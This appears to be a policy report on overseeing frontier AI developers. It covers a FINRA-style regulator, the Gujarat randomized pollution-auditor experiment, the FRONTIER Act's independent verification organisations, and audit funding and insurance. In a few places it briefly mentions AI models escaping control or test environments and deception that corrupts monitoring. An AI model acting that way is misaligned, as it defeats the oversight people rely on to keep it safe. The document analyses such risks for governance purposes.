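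Using a test to decide which models may go on sale can also make the test worse. Developers will train their models to pass it, and if they know the threshold, they can test their models privately and submit one only when they expect a good result. The public may then take a pass as proof that the model is safe, when it shows only that the model did well on what could be measured.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's procedures and continuing monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. This would bring the body's work closer to what FINRA does well. But the body would also find it harder to stop a release, since a developer could have good procedures and still build a dangerous model.

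An AI body would also need more secrecy than FINRA. With early access to every company's models, it would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues want rules for classified findings in place before there are any. FINRA's examinations do not uncover new weapons, so it offers no guidance on what those rules should be.

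### Constitutional limits on private regulators

American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final authority. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, used this principle to challenge FINRA when it tried to expel the firm. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled preliminarily that FINRA probably could not use its fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case on its merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by a principal at a lobbying firm.

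For an AI body, refusing to let a company release its main product could be as serious as expelling a broker. A court might well require a government agency to review the refusal before it took effect. The developer could lose months of sales waiting for the review, but if it could release the model in the meantime, the review might come too late, especially for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. Congress could reduce the problem by setting short deadlines for the agency and deciding in advance what happens while a case is pending.

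Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation has a more basic objection that no deadline would fix. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint officers who exercise its executive power, usually with the Senate's consent. FINRA enforces federal law, but none of its officials are appointed this way. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that any copy would be too. The foundation has made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. FINRA's survival in the Alpine case suggests that courts are not eager to abolish it, though a higher court could still agree with Morgan.

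Morgan's objection is a problem for Thomas, who values the private board because the president could not dismiss its members. Thomas thinks this matters more since *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies at will. But the Constitution requires the supervising agency to have the final say, and the president would control that agency. The board could protect rule drafting and routine testing from political pressure, but not the most important decisions.

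### How self-regulation drifted towards the state

The history of stockbroking suggests that the government's share of the work would also grow over time. When Congress set up the SEC in 1934, it left the stock exchanges to govern themselves and gave the agency reserve powers. William O. Douglas, an early chairman, compared these powers to a loaded shotgun that the government kept behind the door and hoped never to use. Self-regulation then failed often enough that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions.

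The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the same thing to happen to an AI body. If one private organisation writes the standards, tests the models and punishes the developers, people will demand close government supervision. Each new approval or appeal then slows the organisation down, though it was made private so that it could act quickly. Cato accepts that part of the increase in government supervision in finance was justified, because private regulators can exclude a firm from its whole industry.

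Cato proposes several small bodies. One might test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would set a minimum standard for all of them, and only the government could compel or punish. This would suit a narrow product, such as a model for drug design, but a general-purpose frontier model would need to satisfy every body separately. The bodies could also miss a danger outside all of their remits, such as a model that escapes its test environment. Cato also admits that developers might choose the most lenient body.

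### What became of the Bessent plan

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court, but it left open the possibility that these steps could become law later.

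On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and other groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). It is a committee of officials and has no member companies to fund it. Fortune's report does not mention any power to test models or stop a release.

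In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the administration had adopted, changed or dropped the Bessent plan. Bessent sits on the task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and to Wiles, who was reviewing the plan in July. They are well placed to revive it, but they may see the accord as a substitute.

The accord would be weak. Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the agreed steps apply within each company separately. A company that chose its own auditor could also replace it, whereas a broker cannot replace FINRA.

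## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists tested what happens when companies in the Indian state of Gujarat can no longer choose or pay their own auditors. They changed the rules for a random half of a group of factories and compared them with the rest. This makes it much easier to tell what the change achieved than it is with INPO or FINRA, because there were no nuclear plants outside INPO and no similar group of stockbrokers outside FINRA to serve as a comparison.

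### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator, had too few staff to inspect all of the roughly 20,000 plants it oversees. In 1995 farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment. A private audit firm visited each plant three times a year for about a day each time, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the board.

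On paper the system had strong safeguards. Each audit team needed scientific qualifications and had to renew its certificate from the board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

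But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them. Factory owners then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board was not following them up, but they lost.

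### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under a new system and the other 240 kept the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and the plant had to use that auditor. They paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of what the auditor reported. The fee was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

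A team from an engineering college then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The team came without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

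*d = (a − b) / σ*

where *a* is the auditor's reading, *b* is the second team's reading, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the second team's readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, and then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

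Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent second teams to some plants in the old system. They did not tell the auditors in advance or give the board the results. They could then compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

### How repeat measurements expose false readings

A single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a second team's proves little, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day. Over many visits, though, an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low. Under the old system, auditors' readings were too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that gap would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

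The false readings also clustered just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking too good. For small particles in chimney gas, auditors in the old system put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the second teams found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the second teams found 59%.

The second teams would have found the same cluster if factories had been spending just enough on pollution control to pass, or if regulators had set the limit at a level that most factories could just meet. Factories also knew about the auditor's visits in advance and could have cleaned up for them, which may explain part of the gap. But factories in the new system also knew when the auditor was coming, and the auditors' readings there were much closer to the second teams'. Auditors in the old system also reported fewer very low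 particle readings than the second teams found, which makes sense if they were writing down a safe number to save the cost of a measurement.

The results for all pollutants at the end of the second year show how much the new system improved the reports. The figures are rounded from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
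| Within the limit, according to second teams | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to second teams | 10% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly passed about 29 of every 100 readings. The new system cut this to about five, a fall of roughly 80%, and reduced the average understatement of pollution by about 70%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported about twice as many readings just below the limit as the second teams did.

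Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Over the two years, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

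This result is less certain than the one about honesty. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about 0.4 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had violated the rules before and also had high readings for other pollutants.

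The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly the dirtiest, and many of them stayed over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

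Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost society $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures "far from definitive", partly because the estimated harm from pollution may not apply to Gujarat.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a pool. The researchers changed who paid, how much they paid, who chose the auditor and who checked the work, all at the same plants. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

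They also doubted that any of the changes would work well alone. If the auditor gets a fixed fee from a pool but the plant can still choose the auditor, it will choose a lenient one. If someone else chooses the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the plant can offer a bribe, or the auditor can pocket the fee without taking the measurements. If second teams check the readings but the plant still does the hiring, a reputation for leniency will still help an auditor get hired.

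Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other changes must have had some effect without it. When accuracy pay began, the pollution they reported rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus also helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that repeat measurements helped on their own, because auditors in the old system became more accurate soon after a second team visited one of their clients.

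The researchers raised the pool's money for the study, so the factories did not have to pay for these audits. Even auditing all 233 plants would have cost only about $210,000 a year. A permanent pool would need a levy on the factories or money from the state budget. The experiment cannot show whether factory owners would have lobbied to shrink such a levy, or whether the state would have kept up its payments.

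Two years is also a short time for people to learn how to cheat a new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if the second teams began to collude with the auditors.

### Why extra inspections achieved less

A regulator that distrusts private auditors could send its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tested this in Gujarat at the same time. They doubled the rate of inspection at a random group of plants and spread the extra visits among them at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly.

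The board already had a good idea of which plants polluted most. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The extra inspections found many more plants moderately over the limit, but no more with readings of five or ten times the limit. The board rarely punished moderate violators severely. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary of the research, an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors came every day.

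To see why, suppose a plant's pollution controls cost $1,000 a year to run. If each inspection brings a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty, two inspections a year give the plant an expected penalty of $200. Doubling the inspections raises this to $400, and polluting is still cheaper. The plants in Gujarat mostly had the equipment they needed, and it worked well when they ran it.

The economists used the experiment to build a model of how the board and the plants behave. In the model, inspections the board targets itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Assigning auditors at random was useful because it took the choice away from the plants, but choosing plants to inspect at random made no use of what the board knew. A larger inspection budget would therefore probably achieve more if the board could decide where to spend it, and more still if the board replaced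 its rare, harsh penalties with smaller and more certain ones, a change the summary also recommends.

Even so, the board had poor information, because it judged a whole year's pollution from a couple of visits of about half an hour each. This may help explain why honest audits influenced the dirtiest plants when extra inspections did not. The auditors spent about a day at each plant in three seasons, so they could give the board much better evidence against a plant it already suspected.

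### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's permission, and the new system did not begin until January 2015. The board then assigned auditors at random and set their fees in advance, but it left out the repeat measurements. As of 2019, officials were still checking the auditors' reports on paper instead of sending a second team to the plants.

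A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Gujarat left out the part of the experiment that could have caught an auditor taking bribes. 3ie does not report how accurate audits have been since 2015, and the original results may not apply to the weaker version.

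Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. Neither state had a system of private auditors to reform, and as of 2019 both still let factories certify their own compliance once a year.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. They require auditors to be assigned to projects at random and bar them from having a financial interest in the companies they audit. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can use that clause to choose their auditor, it could undo much of the benefit of random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, a commentary on the rules, calls for pooled fees and for regulators to repeat some of the audits, especially higher-risk ones.

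### Hazards that are rare, disputed or hard to measure

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries. The repeat measurements are probably the hardest part to copy. Factories pollute every day, both teams could sample the same pipe, and the law set a limit to compare the readings with. Nobody can take a similar sample to measure the chance that a reactor will melt down or that an AI model will help someone make a weapon.

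Waiting to see what happens does not help much either, because years without a disaster can be consistent with both a low risk and a much higher one, as they are for American reactors. So an auditor who deliberately understated the risk could keep working for years before anyone found out.

Paying for accuracy could do harm where experts disagree. If nobody knows the right answer, an auditor's report can only be checked against another expert's opinion, and auditors would earn more by predicting that opinion than by giving their own. The second expert might also share the auditor's mistake, as the NRC shared the nuclear industry's mistake before Davis-Besse.

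Parts of an AI audit could still be repeated. A second team could rerun a test for dangerous biological knowledge, or check whether a developer restricts access to its model weights. Rerunning a model test is in one way easier than repeating a pollution measurement, because a stored copy of a model does not change between visits. Repeat tests would catch an auditor who had skipped a test or made up the result, but they would not show whether the test measured the right danger.

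Random assignment and a fixed fee do not depend on measuring the hazard, so a pooled fund for AI audits could copy them more easily. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three firms were competent to audit frontier models, each would expect to audit every large developer again soon and might avoid offending any of them. An auditor would also need time to learn how a developer works. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, which reduces how often they have to learn a new company but gives the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

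Honest reports also influenced the factories because the board was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories. An honest audit would probably have less effect on an AI developer under a law with penalties as light as SB 53's.

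## Bills that make AI developers hire independent auditors

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors for years, and the reports were so unreliable that the regulator hardly used them. Most American plans for auditing AI developers would also let the companies choose and pay their auditors, although several would require the auditors to hold a government licence. A leading example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

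### Licensed private overseers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose one version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would decide what result it wants, such as a very low chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and license private regulators to work out how to test for it. Every developer, including Clark's employer, Anthropic, would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. A regulator that did the job badly could lose its licence.

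Dean Ball's version, which he calls private governance, is voluntary. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that a developer that met a licensed body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, while developers that did not take part could still be sued as before. Fathom, a nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, also favours voluntary certification. But Hadfield and Freedman, writing for Fathom, accept that only the government can set minimum standards that apply to everyone.

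Supporters expect competition to make the private verifiers do better work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which opposes the usual design, summarises their argument that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and fixed rules go out of date, while private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete.

Requiring AI developers to hire independent auditors works only if the government can tell a good auditor from a bad one. For car safety or pollution, it can count accidents or measure emissions. But an AI auditor with strict tests and one with weak tests could both go ten years without a catastrophe, and the weak one would probably be cheaper and win more clients. Officials would then have to evaluate the tests, which takes much of the expertise that the auditors were meant to supply.

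### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of a frontier AI audit. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, led the paper. The auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compares the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit covers risks such as deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms like addiction to chatbots.

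The paper recommends auditing the whole company, because a company with a sound product can still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. For example, a developer might protect its public chatbot well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested. Auditors should also look at how the company uses its computing hardware, since unexplained computing time may point to an undisclosed training run.

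Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how much trust an audit deserves.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
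| 3, high | Several years, with access to every model and decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it estimated that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if heavy investment began soon, and level 4 in late 2027. The first compulsory audits would therefore probably be at the lower levels, where the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An auditor who made that assumption might well have accepted Boeing's account of MCAS.

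The cost is tiny for a company worth $1 trillion, so the shortage is mainly of people, not money. By the paper's estimate, only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They have usually had a few weeks or less for each assessment. They have also worked under confidential contracts that developers have a large say in writing. An assessor who wants early access to the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

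### Rules for keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. A developer could not make payment depend on the findings.

The rule against relying on a single client would be the hardest to follow. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only the six largest developers would exceed both limits, since six equal clients would each provide about 17% of its fees. The paper accepts that AI may need a higher threshold, although auditors could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

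These rules still give auditors a reason to want repeat business from the companies they audit. The paper would therefore require someone other than the company to pay the auditor at level 3. It calls for progress towards new payment methods by the end of 2026 but does not choose one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Some of its many contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already assess frontier models. They know better than most people how little access assessors usually get, but their employers could gain business from compulsory audits.

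### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sets tiers of duties that increase with a company's size. Companies in higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
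| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organisation |

A large developer chooses and pays its own compliance auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not base the payment or its amount on the results. The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with sensitive parts removed.

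These rules would prevent the crudest forms of corruption, such as a bonus for a clean report. But a developer could still replace an auditor who wrote a harsh one. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also sets no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

The auditor would mainly check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. That goes further than California's SB 53, but each developer would still set its own risk thresholds. Jim Germer, writing for accountants, argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) that oversight begins too late unless companies also keep records as events happen.

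### Ongoing assessment by an IVO

For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of Fathom's leaders compares this to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. The IVO would also examine models that the developer uses only internally, which SB 53 covers only to a limited extent.

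The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes control. The developer must reduce such risks until the model's expected benefits outweigh them.

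That standard could allow a very dangerous model to pass. Suppose a model will bring $500 billion of benefits but has a 1-in-10 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The damage may fall on people who don't share in the benefits, and the developer would supply much of the evidence about both. Under the bill, the IVO proposes its own methods for making the judgment, subject to the Under Secretary's approval.

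The reporting rules are better. At least every six months, the IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold bad findings. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether it thinks those fixes are enough.

If the IVO decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating a suspension could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other breaches.

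The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" the IVO's findings. This is the bill's nearest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the extra assessment is optional, and the bill does not require a different IVO to conduct it.

### Who watches the IVOs

To get a licence, an organisation would have to explain its methods, name its subcontractors and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose where their money comes from. An IVO would lose its licence if it misled the government about its plan, departed from it in ways that seriously weakened its work, lost its independence or let its methods go out of date.

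An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO in doubt would therefore be safer reporting a problem than keeping quiet. This incentive is sensible, but it depends on somebody discovering the failure. If there were only two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence, because that IVO's clients would have trouble finding another.

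An IVO's main risk would be losing its licence, because the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Brundage and colleagues see a case for some legal protection, because auditors have much less money than developers and might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But they want the protection to depend on good practice and to ensure that someone is always liable. Under the bill, the developer could still be liable, but an IVO would not have to compensate victims for harm caused by mere carelessness.

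GAO, Congress's audit office, would report every year on the market for independent verification organisations (IVOs). It would count them, assess whether they could meet demand, and look for threats to their independence from the industry. GAO could only make recommendations, but it has criticised regulators before, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

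Most of this supervision has no dedicated source of money. The bill requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers a fee that covers only the cost of running the register of developers. Licensing the IVOs, reading their reports and checking their methods would need an appropriation from Congress. If Congress provided too little, developers would keep buying audits from auditors whom hardly anyone was checking.

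### Where the bill stands

Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent it to two committees. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. On 16 September, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, asked House leaders to act urgently on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

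By early December Trahan had released a revised version. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though he and Trahan are still talking. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

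The revised FRONTIER Act also has competitors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which gives some force to the voluntary accord of September, in which several companies promised to work with such auditors. But if the companies choose the auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest without the licensing system that the FRONTIER Act would create.

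### Illinois, Connecticut and California

States have moved faster than Congress. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A careless developer cannot decline the audits, but they don't begin until 2028, and developers could release several new models before then.

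Connecticut's legislature enacted a voluntary pilot in the spring of 2026. As the Institute for Law & AI describes it, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The limit of five should make the IVOs easier to supervise. But it may be hard to learn much from the pilot, because companies will decide whether to take part. The same problem made the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme difficult to judge.

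California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered developers a bigger reward, protection from tort lawsuits, for meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that included compulsory audits. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study IVOs.

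A liability shield makes the conflict of interest worse. If certification protects a company from a possible $1 billion judgment, the company has a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier and less reason to take care. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Connecticut's arrangement is safer because a court could still find a certified company negligent.

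### Enron and the regulator of auditors

The best-known warning about letting a company choose and pay its auditor comes from financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

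Defenders of client-paid auditing argue that an auditor depends on its reputation and will not risk it for one client. Andersen had a strong reputation, and the Enron scandal destroyed the firm. But the partners who worked on Enron's accounts had more to gain from keeping Enron happy than the rest of the firm did. An AI auditor could have the same problem if the staff who examine a developer depend on its business for their bonuses or promotion.

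Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB sets standards for firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. It is funded by a compulsory levy, paid mostly by listed companies in proportion to their market value, so an audit firm cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere. The act also restricted the consulting that auditors can do for their audit clients. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the act made a committee of independent directors responsible for this instead of the managers who prepare the accounts.

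Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would inspect audits, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of firms that audited badly. Like FINRA, it could pay its staff more than the government does. To reduce the risk of capture, its board would have significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

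The Under Secretary would do much of this job under the FRONTIER Act, but without the levy. Extending the registration fee to cover the supervision of IVOs would be a small change and would bring the bill closer to the PCAOB model. AI audits would still be harder to check than financial ones, because a second auditor can confirm a bank balance but may be just as unsure as the first about what a model could do.

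### Disclosure and rotation

The mildest remedy is to make auditors disclose their financial ties and change clients every few years. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors, as the United Kingdom does with the auditors of listed companies. Disclosure costs little and would help outsiders spot an auditor that got most of its income from one developer. A new auditor might also notice mistakes that the previous one had grown used to.

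Neither disclosing a conflict of interest nor rotating auditors removes it. Gujarat required factories to change auditors after three years, but auditors still reported false readings because each factory chose the next auditor too. Rotation also discards what an auditor has learned. An auditor that needs six months to understand a developer's systems and must leave after three years spends a sixth of its time learning.

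### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so contributions would rise automatically as the industry grew. Companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. By AVERI's estimates, even $10 million would probably pay for an audit at the higher levels of assurance.

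This is close to the arrangement that made auditors more honest in Gujarat, except that the researchers there also checked a sample of the auditors' readings. The fund should do the same, and it could afford to. Its governance is a bigger worry. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report. A law could make contributions compulsory, but companies might then lobby for a lower rate or for friendlier people to run the fund.

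Capital spending is also a poor basis for the contribution, because a developer that rents its computing has less of it than one that builds data centres. The FRONTIER Act's measure of AI development spending would be fairer, since it counts money whether or not the company records it as investment. A company that only just qualified as very large on that measure would have spent $10 billion over three years. At 0.05% it would owe about $1.7 million a year, enough for a level 2 audit but not for the more thorough level 3. Funding a level 3 audit for every such company would require a higher rate or some of the money from the biggest contributors.

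### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay for accidents and loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it has a reason to hire a strict auditor. Insurers can also make their customers safer, because preventing claims lets them attract business with lower premiums and earn more from the policies they have already sold. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive (Institute for Law & AI).

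Insurance works best for accidents common enough to price. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $20 billion, about the most that Trout thinks one company can buy. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year, the insurer needs at least $200 million a year to cover its expected losses. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it needs only $2 million. Insurers would not quickly learn which estimate is right, because even at the higher risk there is about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. In the meantime, insurers that underestimated the risk could offer the lowest premiums and win the business.

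The insurer's own loss is also limited. The $200 million safety programme in the earlier example would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion, but it would reduce the expected loss of an insurer with $20 billion at stake by only $20 million. Like a judgment-proof company, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on the programme.

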